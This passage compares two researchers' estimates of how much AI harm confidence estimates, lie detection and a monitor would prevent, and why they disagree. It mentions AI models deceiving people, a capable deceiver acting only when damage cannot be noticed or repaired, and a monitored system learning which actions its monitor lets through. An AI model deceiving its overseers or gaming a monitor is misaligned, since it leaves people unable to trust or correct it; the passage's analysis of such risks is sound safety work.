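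Agreeing about companies wouldn't end their disagreement either. If Viktor adopted Ines's view of companies, he would value confidence estimates at 0.6%, still far below lie detection. If Ines adopted his, she would value them at 1.4%, below the monitor but still above lie detection. For either to reverse their ranking of confidence estimates and lie detection, they would have to change their mind about how much of the harm comes from mistakes. Confidence estimates rank above lie detection if mistakes cause more than about 38% of the harm under Ines's view of companies, or more than about 64% under Viktor's.

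Ines's best argument is that mistakes are already common and easy to document, while much of the evidence of deception comes from models that researchers pressured, instructed or trained to deceive. Viktor's best argument is that the harm so far is a poor guide to the worst harm. People usually notice and repair mistakes, but a capable deceiver would act only when people couldn't notice or repair the damage.

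Both researchers rank the monitor second. A funder who weighted their opinions equally would choose it, because it would prevent 3.0% of the harm on average, compared with 2.2% for each of the others. Viktor would still want to know whether its 3% effect on deception would last once the monitored system had learned which actions the monitor lets through.
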